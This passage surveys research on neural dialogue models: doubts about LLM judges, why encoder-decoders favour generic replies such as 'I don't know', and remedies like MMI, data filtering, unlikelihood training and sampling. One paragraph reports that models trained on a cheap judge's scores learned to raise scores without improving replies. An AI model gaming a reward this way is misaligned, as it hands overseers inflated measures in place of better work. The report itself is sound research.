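We can infer little from these results about the strongest judges, because the rules allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion weights. The ratings were also doubtful. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, who entered the competition, found in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) that the rating scales differed between the training and test data and that each conversation had only one rater. Their networks' predictions of relevance and curiosity ratings had correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 with the actual ratings on the validation data, but −0.10 and 0.09 on the test data.

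Other studies find that human and language-model ratings of conversation quality agree closely. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found very high correlations between the two for coherence and similar qualities. In *MultiTalk* (2026), which covers spoken conversations among several people, the better of two judges reached agreement of at least 0.84 on 100 samples from five dialogue models. Agreement is easier to reach when some of the models are clearly worse than others, as it was for ADEM when it scored replies from four sources.

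A language-model judge also has biases. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) lists an answer's position, its length, and whether the judge wrote it as known influences on the score. These biases do more harm when researchers train a dialogue model on the scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people's judgments at only 0.34 for the intention of replies and 0.35 for their style, over 50 everyday conversations. The researchers used a much smaller and cheaper judge for training, and some of the resulting models learned to raise their scores without writing better replies.

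## Why do the models so often answer "I don't know"?

With beam search, Serban and colleagues' film-script models gave mostly generic replies, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". Even some of the better replies were stock phrases. The reply to "i guess i'll be going now" was "i'll see you tomorrow", and the reply to "what's the matter, honey?" was "i don't know". The plain recurrent network also gave generic replies, so the turn-by-turn design was not the cause.

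Li and colleagues found that four sentences made up 32% of the replies from their four-layer LSTM encoder-decoder, which was trained on subtitles. The four were "I don't know", a longer version saying the speaker doesn't know what the other person means, a remark that something seemed a bad idea, and "Oh my god". Only 0.45% of sentences in the training subtitles contain "I don't know", so the model was not simply repeating phrases as often as film characters use them. A model trained on Twitter answered "How are you doing?" with "I'm good, thanks", but its replies became duller as the messages became more complicated.

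Li and colleagues also printed part of the subtitle model's ranked list of replies to "what is your name?", which they generated with a beam of 200. Each reply's score is its average log-probability per token, so a score closer to zero means a more likely reply.

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.91 |
| I don't know! | −0.92 |
| I don't know, sir. | −0.92 |
| Oh, my god! | −0.97 |
| My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
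| My name is John. | −1.58 |
| My name's John. | −1.59 |

The researchers picked the names by hand from further down the list. The small gap applies to every token, so it compounds. If "I don't know." and "My name is Robert." each have six tokens, counting the full stop and the end marker, the first is exp(6 × 0.64), or about 47, times as probable as the second. The model had learned that a name is a suitable answer, but it gave each particular name far less probability than "I don't know."

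### Too little data and too many common words

Serban and colleagues suggested a shortage of data as one of several causes, but it can't be the main one. A message in a conversation is more ambiguous than a sentence to translate, so a model needs more examples to learn what follows it, and with too few it may learn only the most common turns. However, Li and colleagues trained on 20 million pairs of subtitles, about a hundred times the number of exchanges in MovieTriples, and still got generic replies.

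Serban and colleagues also thought two earlier turns might be too little context to narrow down the reply. They suggested giving the models longer conversations and other information, such as sound and pictures.

Their remaining suggestion concerns the training loss, which counts every token equally. Most tokens in the scripts are punctuation marks and pronouns, so training mostly corrects how the model uses those and seldom corrects its choice of topic words. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea. A token's total contribution to the loss is its number of occurrences multiplied by its average loss. If the average loss is about the same for all tokens, a word that makes up 3% of the text contributes 300 times as much as one that makes up 0.01%.

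In one study, an encoder-decoder began 72% of its test replies with "i", while people began 14% of the training replies that way. The word "not" made up about 5% of the model's tokens, compared with 1% of the training tokens. The first word matters a lot because "i" is most likely to lead to phrases such as "i'm not" and "i don't".

These counts don't prove that training gave "i" too much probability, because the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. If the model gave "i" the correct probability of 14% after every message, and gave every other first word less, it would still begin every reply with "i". Giving frequent tokens less weight in the loss made the replies more varied, but that could happen whether or not the original probabilities were wrong.

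### Over-confidence

In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) reviewed three existing explanations: the models have too little variability, the rule for choosing a reply favours generic ones, and the message has too little influence on the decoder. The first was the reason for adding random numbers in VHRED. Jiang and de Rijke added a fourth explanation, over-confidence, meaning that the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens when it should spread it more widely.

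Jiang and de Rijke trained encoder-decoders with and without attention and plotted the ten most likely tokens at each step of the reply to one message, a suggestion to "recognize the brilliance in everyone". The probability of the top token tended to rise as the reply went on, which they call a "snowball effect". With every step, the decoder's state depends more on the words already in the reply and less on the message. The model without attention began to repeat itself, and the model with attention produced the word "overlapping", which had nothing to do with the message.

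The plots are thin evidence, since they cover a single message. Probabilities also normally rise within a sentence, since a word like "know" is easy to predict after "I don't". Showing over-confidence would require checking whether tokens with a predicted probability of 90% are correct less than 90% of the time, which Jiang and de Rijke did not do. They proposed remedies but did not test them. In the 2019 paper, Jiang and colleagues treated over-confidence as a symptom of the imbalance between frequent and rare tokens, no longer as a separate cause.

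### Many good replies to one message

The best-supported explanation is that a message can have many good replies. Suppose someone asks "What shall we do tonight?" and a model assigns a probability of 1% to each of 98 specific suggestions and 2% to "I don't know". A program that picks the most likely reply will always return "I don't know", even though the model assigns a total probability of 98% to specific replies. If people really do answer the question in these proportions, all of the model's probabilities are correct.

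The evasion wins only because the competition is so divided. If it has probability e, and n specific replies share the rest equally, each of them gets (1 − e)/n. The evasion is the likeliest reply when

e > 1 / (n + 1)

Suppose a model picks the single most probable reply, and all the specific replies to a message are equally likely. If there are 98 specific replies, "I don't know" needs a probability of only about 1% to be chosen, so 2% is enough. If there are 20, it needs about 4.8%, and at 2% the model would choose a specific reply instead.

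If "I don't know" had a probability of 0.45% after every message, roughly its rate in the subtitles, it would be the most likely reply whenever at least 222 equally likely replies shared the remaining probability. "What is your name?" easily has that many answers, since each name makes a different reply and the same name can be worded in different ways, such as "My name is John" and "My name's John". In Li and colleagues' list, about fifty names as probable as Robert would together be more probable than "I don't know."

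Translation has less of this problem because translations of a sentence vary less than replies to it. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who writes "I would add Metropolis to the list." Among the replies, one praises the film, one praises its director and one asks whether it is based on a book. Two French translations of the same sentence differ only slightly. A network trained on all the replies can lower its loss by giving each word a probability in proportion to how often it occurs among them. Common words such as "I" and "film" then get higher probabilities than "director" and "background", which would make a more interesting reply.

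Wu and colleagues also derive that, once the model has chosen its words, their order depends very little on the message. The derivation relies on rough assumptions, such as that every informative message has the same number of replies.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show that the problem can affect even a perfectly trained model. They imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations, and a training set in which someone has replaced a small share of the translations with one of ten bad outputs. A good translation remains the most likely output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if a scientific paper had 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, a bad output would become the most likely one once bad examples made up more than about 8 in every 10³⁰. At that rate, sampling from the model would practically never produce a bad abstract, but searching for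 the most likely abstract would always return one.

They also searched for the exact most likely outputs of real language models. For LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion weights, the most likely response to 71% of 1,000 instructions was no text at all. Most of the instructions that did get text asked for a fact with a single answer. For two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, the share of empty responses fell to 16% and 8%, and these were generally responses to open-ended questions. An empty response isn't "I don't know", but it is the most likely response for the same reason, which is that it can be written in only one way.

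### Shuffling a translation corpus

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested the explanation by making translation more like dialogue. They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and shuffled the German sentences in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the pairs, so that each affected English sentence was paired with a random German one. A shuffled sentence could have almost any "translation", which is an extreme version of a message with many possible replies. The network, its settings and the sentences stayed the same.

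The network was an encoder-decoder with GRUs and attention, and the researchers used beam search with a beam of 12. They also trained a network of the same design on 221,000 pairs of lines from the Cornell film scripts. They compared the output with the human text on length and two measures of content, word rarity and word entropy. Word rarity is the average negative log-probability of the words, based on their frequency in the training text. Word entropy measures how evenly the output is spread over different words.

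| Text | Length, compared with human text | Word rarity | Word entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue, human | 100% | 8.79 | 8.91 | – |
| Film dialogue, model | 81% | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation, human | 100% | 11.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Translation, model | 99% | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% of pairs shuffled | 98% | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 97% | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 93% | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
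| 100% shuffled | 74% | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

The dialogue model wrote shorter replies than people did, with more common and less varied words. The ordinary translation model hardly differed from the human translators, but as the shuffling increased, the translation model's output became shorter and its words more common and less varied. The entropy figures are evidently in bits, so 9.98 is equivalent to drawing evenly from about 1,000 words and 4.46 to drawing evenly from about 22. For the film dialogue, the equivalent is about 480 words for people and 240 for the model.

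The experiment shows that breaking the connection between input and output is enough to make a good translation model write short, repetitive text. Nothing else changed, so neither the encoder-decoder design nor the German sentences can account for the difference.

It is less clear that this happens in dialogue. Most of the damage came when the share of shuffled pairs rose from 75% to 100%, and the 98-reply example suggests why. When three quarters of the pairs are shuffled, a quarter of the evidence still supports the right translation. The rest is divided among millions of unrelated sentences, none of them likely enough to outrank it, so the search still finds the translation. Once all the pairs are random, the English sentence carries no information, and the search returns whatever German is most likely in general. Film dialogue is somewhere in between, because a reply does depend on the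 message, but several replies may suit it equally well. Shuffling doesn't reproduce this.

The translation corpus was also 26 times as large as the dialogue corpus, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap between 81% and 99%. Wei and colleagues used short length and common words as a proxy for generic replies and did not count evasions. They used only beam search, so the experiment can't show whether random samples from the same models would have been dull. They conclude only that having many plausible replies could be one cause of the problem.

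Earlier research had found that the hidden state of a translation network reflects how much the network has written. Wei and colleagues tried to predict the position in the sentence from the decoder's state with a linear formula. This explained 87% of the variation in ordinary translation but only 17% in dialogue, which might help to explain why the dialogue replies were too short. Shuffling half of the translation pairs lowered the figure to 62%. But with all the pairs shuffled it rose again to 85%, which doesn't fit this idea because the output was then at its shortest. Wei and colleagues write that they have no good explanation for this.

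### Is the fault in the model or in the search?

The model in the 98-reply example is faultless, and the reply is bland only because the search picks the likeliest one. Serban and colleagues saw signs of this in their film-script models. When they sampled replies instead of using beam search, the replies had a wide variety of topic-specific words and often stayed on subject. They reported no counts or ratings of these samples.

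Li and colleagues rejected sampling, arguing that researchers should find a proper objective and optimise it exactly instead of adding noise to an inadequate one. Their objective was maximum mutual information (MMI), which favours replies that are specific to the message. However, they still trained their models by maximum likelihood and applied MMI only when choosing a reply, so their method, like sampling, left the trained model unchanged.

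Their results also show that a more thorough search can make replies blander. On Twitter data, the number of distinct two-word sequences was 10.7% of the number of words generated with a beam of 200, and 14.8% with greedy decoding, which often misses the most likely reply. The greedy replies also scored slightly higher on BLEU (4.51 against 4.31).

The most thorough argument against the search comes from research on translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, compared random samples from translation models with beam-search output and with human translations. The samples were close to the human translations in length and in their use of words and word pairs, while the beam-search output was usually shorter and differed more from the training data. When they drew 1,000 samples for each sentence, the different translations they found covered, on average, only between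 16% and 58% of the total probability, depending on the languages. They argue that because the probability is spread so thinly, the most likely translation is close to an arbitrary choice, and its faults are weak evidence about the model.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) disputes part of this argument. The most likely output of a particular length is often good, which would be surprising if the most likely output overall were bad because its probability is tiny. Yoshida and colleagues had studied a translation model whose most likely output was empty for 58% of sentences. When they fixed the output at a sufficient length, the most likely sentence was nearly always fluent. This suggests that a few degenerate outputs, such as the empty one, have higher probability than the good ones.

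Other researchers blame the model. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) tests whether beam search misses text that the model scores higher. The paper counts a search error when the human reply scores higher than the one beam search returned, and a model error when the returned reply scores higher. In a model trained to write replies, the output of beam search had extremely low perplexity, so the paper attributes the dull text mainly to model errors. But this test would record a model error even for the perfect model in the 98-reply example if the human reply was one of the specific ones, because "I don't know" would score higher.

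There is better evidence that training matters. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) describes a model that scored "I don't know" above the recorded reply for 71.5% of its training messages. Better training settings reduced this to under 5%. Wu and colleagues had people rate replies from an encoder-decoder trained on Chinese social media, and 27% were judged informative. Re-ranking the replies by maximum mutual information (MMI) raised that share to only 28%, while changing the training loss raised it to 36%.

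Whether sampling is a practical alternative also depends on how good the model is. A weak model spreads too much probability over words that don't fit, and sampling will pick some of them. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes a much larger model, Meena, which Google trained on 867 million pairs of contexts and replies. Even with that much data, its ten beam-search replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" were mostly versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." But random samples were usable and more varied, mentioning snorkelling, the smell of the sea and a move to Hawaii to study marine biology. The researchers say that sampling works here because the model's perplexity is low.

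*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods for language models, reflects the now common view that beam search is prone to repetition and less suited to dialogue than to translation. Sampling doesn't completely remove the problem. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that language models still often give a narrow range of expected answers to open-ended questions. The answers were already very similar after the first stage of training on example responses. Models without that training also converged on preferred answers when the prompt led them to respond like an assistant, so at least part of the narrowness existed before that stage.

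## What made the replies less bland?

Researchers made encoder-decoder replies more varied by changing how the program chooses a reply, the training data, or the training objective. The number of different words in the replies often rose sharply, but people's opinion of the replies usually improved much less. Several methods also made replies less fluent or less relevant.

### Maximum mutual information

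Ordinary search picks the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, written p(T | S). Li and colleagues added a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message. Their rule, MMI, picks the T that maximises

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply without a message to answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0, the rule is ordinary search. If λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of p(T | S) / p(T), which measures how much the message raises the probability of the reply.

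Suppose that the model gives "I don't know" twice the probability of a specific reply, but that "I don't know" is also fifty times as common in general:

| Reply | Probability given the message | Probability without it | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.005 | −3.91 | −1.26 |
| Specific reply | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | 0.00 |

With λ at 0.5, "I don't know" scores −3.91 + 0.5 × 5.30 = −1.26 and the specific reply scores −4.61 + 0.5 × 9.21 = 0, so the specific reply ranks higher. In this example, any λ above about 0.18 reverses the order.

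Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the same rule. It allows us to replace p(T) with p(T | S) × p(S) / p(S | T), and the score becomes

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest favours replies that make the message easier to guess, since p(S | T) is the probability of the message given the reply. "I don't know" reveals little about the message. In the example, it makes the message 4 times as probable as before, while the specific reply makes it 100 times as probable.

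Neither form works well as written. The first penalises any probable sentence, including a grammatical one, so the search tended to return ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore penalised only the first few words, since these largely determine the rest of the reply and the ungrammatical stretches usually came later. The second form can only score a finished reply, so it can't guide a word-by-word search. For this form, they generated candidates with a beam of 200 and re-ranked them with a second network trained to predict messages from replies.

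Some models were trained on film subtitles and others on Twitter conversations. The subtitle models were tested on film scripts. In this table, "distinct words" is the number of different words divided by the total number of words in the replies, and the last column gives the same ratio for two-word sequences.

| Training data and method | BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
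| Subtitles, ordinary search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Subtitles, first-words penalty | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Subtitles, re-ranking | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |
| Twitter, ordinary search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter, first-words penalty | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter, re-ranking | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |

On subtitles, the first-words penalty more than tripled the number of different words per thousand, from about 6 to 18. Both methods also raised BLEU, but Li and colleagues had tuned the settings to maximise that score.

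Judges only slightly preferred the re-ranked replies. For 1,000 Twitter messages, five judges compared the re-ranked reply with the one from ordinary beam search. The average gain was 0.11, which presumably means that they chose the re-ranked reply about 11 percentage points more often. The gain over greedy decoding was 0.08. Li and colleagues had also told the judges to prefer the more specific reply, the quality that MMI selects for.

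The penalty clearly improved some of the printed replies. When asked "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary subtitle model answered "I don't know." and the penalised version answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But the penalised version replied to "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which isn't generic but hardly responds to the remark. Its candidate replies to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-four" and "Long."

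Re-ranking helped less on subtitles because the candidates were already dull. In his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li explains that the candidates from a beam search often differ only in punctuation or a word ending, and he changes the search to make them more varied. Suppose the beam has room for two phrases and "he is" scores −1.0, "he has" −1.2, "it is" −1.3 and "it has" −1.6. An ordinary search keeps the two that begin with "he". Li's version lowers each phrase's score by a fixed amount multiplied by its rank among phrases with the same beginning. If the amount is 0.3, "he is" falls to −1.3 and "it is" to −1.6, but "he has" ranks second and falls to −1.8. The search therefore keeps "he is" and "it is".

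### A retest, and a loss that discounts common words

In their 2019 work on word frequency, Jiang and colleagues tested MMI again on their own encoder-decoders. On subtitles, re-ranking raised the number of distinct word pairs from 8.6 to 12.2 per hundred words, and the first-words penalty raised it to 10.7. But training the ordinary model a little longer with smaller batches, without MMI, raised it to 14.2. On Twitter, re-ranking lowered the figure from 17.7 to 15.2. They think the reversed network's task was unreliable there because it had to predict two earlier turns by different people from a single reply. This agrees with the small effect that Wu and colleagues found for MMI on Chinese social media.

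To make replies less bland, Jiang and colleagues multiply each token's training loss by a weight that falls as the token becomes more common in the model's output. The most common token gets a weight of zero. They apply this loss to a model already trained in the usual way, because training with it from the start gave no consistent gain. Distinct word pairs rose to 20.5 per hundred words on subtitles and 24.2 on Twitter.

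Three people judged each of 1,000 Twitter conversations, comparing a reply from this model with one from another system. They preferred the new model to the ordinary one by 39% to 22%, to the first-words penalty by 51% to 19%, and to re-ranking by 62% to 21%. Both MMI versions lost by more than the ordinary model did, so these raters might well have preferred the ordinary replies to the MMI ones. Jiang and colleagues report that their loss makes training less stable, and on Twitter it lowered BLEU slightly, from 8.77 to 8.33.

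### Removing generic lines from the training data

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, left the model alone and removed generic lines from its training data. To find them, they calculated an entropy for each reply t:

H(t) = −Σ p(s | t) log₂ p(s | t)

The sum runs over all the messages s that t answers in the data, and p(s | t) is the share of t's appearances that follow s. A reply that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0, while one that follows three different messages once each has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Csaky and colleagues applied the same formula to messages, where high entropy identifies open-ended questions such as "What did you do today?"

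The main dataset was DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations with about 90,000 turns. Around 87% of its lines have an entropy of 0, mostly because they appear only once. With a threshold of 1 bit, filtering out generic replies removed 7.0% of the training pairs, filtering out open-ended messages removed 5.6%, and doing both removed 12.2%. Grouping similar lines first, so that "how are you?" with different names attached would count as one line, introduced errors, and filtering worked better without it.

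Filtering the replies worked best. A Transformer trained on the filtered data wrote replies averaging 10.9 words, compared with 8.6 without filtering, and its BLEU-2 score rose from 0.135 to 0.159. It did better on 16 of 17 automatic measures. The exception was the share of distinct words, which fell from 0.029 to 0.027. The advantage shrank after much longer training, when BLEU-2 was 0.341 with filtering and 0.333 without.

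Filtering the replies helped less on noisier data. On the Cornell film scripts, it lengthened the model's output from 8.1 to 12.0 words but made the words slightly more common on average. On Twitter, the share of distinct words fell. Csaky and colleagues did not ask people to rate the replies.

### Testing models on their own training data

Khayrallah and Sedoc did ask people, and they also measured how strongly a model favours "I don't know". For each training pair, they checked whether the model gave a higher score per token to the recorded reply or to "I don't know". A model should favour the recorded reply, since it was trained on that reply to that message.

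They trained Transformers on DailyDialog, with and without Csaky and colleagues' filter, and then tuned ordinary settings such as vocabulary size, learning rate and dropout rate. They chose the best settings by METEOR, which scores a reply's overlap with several human replies. People then rated the models' replies to 100 new messages on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Recorded reply beat "I don't know" | Fluency | Coherence | Interest |
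|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.5% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Filtered data | 37.9% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Tuned settings | 95.3% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data and tuned settings | 89.2% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Human replies | – | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Tuning the settings did far more than filtering to stop the model from preferring "I don't know". This suggests that poor training caused part of the problem in earlier papers. It also makes their comparisons harder to trust, because a new method may look good only against an untuned baseline.

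But tuning hardly made the replies more interesting, raising their average rating from 2.6 to 2.7. This may be partly because the test covers only one or two evasions, so a model can rank "I don't know" below the recorded reply and still choose another safe line. The test also used training messages, and a model can score well on those by remembering them. On new messages, all the models scored lower but ranked in the same order.

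Only the combination of filtering and tuning clearly raised interest, to 3.3, but it also lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.4 and coherence from 3.5 to 3.1. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred replies from the models trained on unfiltered data. The filter can't distinguish an evasion from a useful common reply, such as "Yes, please", so it probably removes some of the data from which a model learns to respond sensibly.

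### Rewarding a longer conversation

A generic reply also makes the next turn harder. In one conversation between two copies of an MMI model, the first copy's "See you later" led to the same words from the other, and they repeated it until the simulation ended. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a model on such simulated conversations, using reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The reward for each reply was

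0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × new information + 0.5 × coherence

A reply scores high on ease of answering if the other speaker is unlikely to respond with one of eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea". It scores high on new information if the encoder's summary of it differs from that of the same speaker's previous turn. Coherence combines the two probabilities used in MMI, that of the reply given the conversation and that of the preceding turn given the reply. It is meant to prevent the model from earning a reward with varied nonsense.

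"Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation" first trained an encoder-decoder on about 80 million subtitle pairs, then adjusted it to produce replies with high mutual information, and finally trained it further by having two copies talk to each other for up to five turns. The test started a conversation from each of 1,000 messages and counted the turns until one copy gave a dull reply or largely repeated itself. The plain encoder-decoder lasted 2.68 turns on average, the maximum mutual information (MMI) model 3.40 and the new model 4.48. This measure favours the new model because its reward penalised the same sort of dull phrase that ended a conversation.

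Human judges compared it with the MMI model in three ways:

| What the judges compared | New model better | MMI model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| How easy a single reply is to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The training greatly improved whole conversations but barely improved single replies. The model often gained its advantage by ending a reply with a question. For example, when asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while the MMI model answered only "I'm 16."

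Li, Monroe and colleagues report that the model sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic. When two copies of it talked to each other, they also got into longer loops, repeatedly asking each other's name and age, because each copy received only the last two turns. They regard the hand-written reward as the basic limitation and would have preferred rewards from people.

### Penalising words during training

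Maximum-likelihood training has no special penalty for a bad alternative to the recorded word. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame this objective for giving too much probability to repetition and to common words, and added a term that pushes chosen words down. As *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) sets it out, the extra loss at each step is

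−Σ log(1 − p(c | previous words))

where the sum covers a list of unwanted words c. An unwanted word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. In the simplest version the unwanted words are all those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. In another version, the model first writes a continuation of its own, and the loss penalises the words in any sequence that it repeats. Training then alternates equally between this loss and the ordinary one.

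Welleck and colleagues found that both versions made a language model's text less repetitive and less dull without raising its perplexity. The improvement appeared with ordinary greedy decoding and beam search, so the change was in the model's probabilities. The method penalizes whatever words are in its list, but the lists described here target repetition, so it would not penalize the first "I don't know" in a conversation.

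The simple version can also make the text less relevant. Since the probabilities of all words must add up to 1, lowering some raises others. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) shows analytically that the simple version can raise the probability of words unrelated to the text. It can also fail to lower the probability of an unwanted word when the list contains several others.

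### Sampling with limits

Shao, Gouws and colleagues (2017), in *Generating High-Quality and Informative Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, combined sampling with MMI to limit the damage from badly chosen words. They trained on over 2.3 billion messages, mostly from Reddit. Their program writes a reply in segments of ten tokens, and for each segment it samples several candidates and keeps the one with the highest value of

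p(segment | message, reply so far) / Σ p(segment | other message, reply so far)

The sum covers 15 unrelated messages picked at random, so it is large for a segment that would fit any message. This is approximately MMI with λ = 1. Re-ranking each segment, not only the finished reply, lets specific wording influence the rest of the reply.

A third of the new method's replies were longer than 100 characters, while the comparison model, a beam search with a bonus for length, hardly ever wrote one that long. Raters' scores for the new method held steady as replies got longer, while the comparison model's fell. Plain beam search was still better for short replies, so Shao and colleagues used it whenever its reply was under 40 characters and the new method otherwise. Only 67 of 200 replies came from the new method. Raters preferred this combination in 103 cases and the comparison model in 77, with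 no preference in the other 20. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Some of the longer replies made little sense, such as one in which the speaker has a cold and therefore doesn't have any colds.

Nucleus sampling, a simpler limit that Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2019, became standard for language models. It keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9, and samples only from those. If a model gives "it" a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.1, then with a total of 0.9 the program drops "no" and chooses "it" 56% of the time and "yes" 44%. This removes most of the odd words, but it also excludes every unlikely reply, including good ones. Welleck and colleagues object that it leaves the model's poor probabilities unchanged.

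### Are today's language models bland for the same reason?

Large language models seldom answer "I don't know" to a simple question, but they give similar answers to open-ended ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 real requests with many possible good answers and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, using nucleus sampling. They converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

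Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. With another sampling method, designed to give more varied text, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that answers to different requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. When they compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

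They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 81% of 750 answers, while many other comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, were rarer. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the request, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers measurably more varied. Among answers with a clear main idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers with no clear main idea about doubled.

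The cause is probably at least partly different from the one in 2015. Sampling restores variety that a search for the most likely reply hides, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues were already sampling, so their models must have concentrated probability on a few answers. MMI would also be less useful here, because it penalizes replies that are likely after any message, and a river metaphor is likely only after a request for a metaphor about time.

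The source of the concentration is unsettled. Jiang, Chai and colleagues list the training text, the later training that teaches a model how to respond, memorised passages and text written by other models as possible sources, but tested none of them. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* found that answers were already alike after training on example responses, which points to the later training, though some models converged without it.

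The models may also be reproducing a human habit. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model trained to predict human text would learn to do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that testing this would require human answers to the same requests, which neither study has. They tried to collect some by paying people online, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

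## Do the replies depend on what was said before?

Some replies don't fit the last message, such as "I don't know" in answer to "What is your name?" Others fit the last message but not the earlier conversation. For example, a customer might tell a restaurant's chatbot about a nut allergy and, two turns later, ask for a dessert. The reply "Try the almond cake" would answer the request but ignore the allergy.

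Encoder-decoders are prone to ignoring earlier turns. Vinyals and Le's subtitle model was trained on sentence pairs, so it could learn to use only the line just before the reply. Even with longer training conversations, a network without attention has to fit all the turns into one fixed-size state, where new tokens can overwrite older information. The gates can learn to protect that information, but training does little to encourage this, because the last message and the words already in the reply are enough to predict most of what comes next. HRED's context network shortens the path from earlier turns but doesn't change what training rewards.

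### Damaging the history

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained models on unaltered conversations, then altered the history at test time and measured how much this raised the perplexity of the recorded reply. If shuffling the turns barely raises it, the model can't have been relying much on their order.

They tested an LSTM encoder-decoder, the same network with attention, and a Transformer. All were small, with two layers and 128 to 300 numbers in each hidden state. The conversations came from four datasets:

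- DailyDialog, the set of everyday conversations
- Persona Chat, small talk between online workers playing assigned characters
- MutualFriends, in which two people work out which friend they have in common
- bAbI, a set of artificial restaurant bookings

On DailyDialog, where conversations average about eight turns, the results were:

| Change to the history | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
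|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Keep only the last turn | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Drop the first turn | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Drop the last turn | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Shuffle the turns | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Reverse the turns | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Shuffle the words in each turn | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| Remove all nouns | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |

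When the plain LSTM was given just the last turn, it predicted the reply only about 0.07 bits per token worse than with the full history. Attention made the older turns more useful, since removing them raised perplexity nearly three times as much for the LSTM with attention as it did for the plain LSTM.

The Transformer had the lowest perplexity but was the least sensitive to most kinds of damage. Shuffling the words within turns raised its perplexity by only 0.15, while removing the nouns raised it by 2.60. This suggests that it relied on which words occurred and made little use of their order. Such a model could detect that a conversation is about buying a coat but would have trouble identifying the buyer and the seller.

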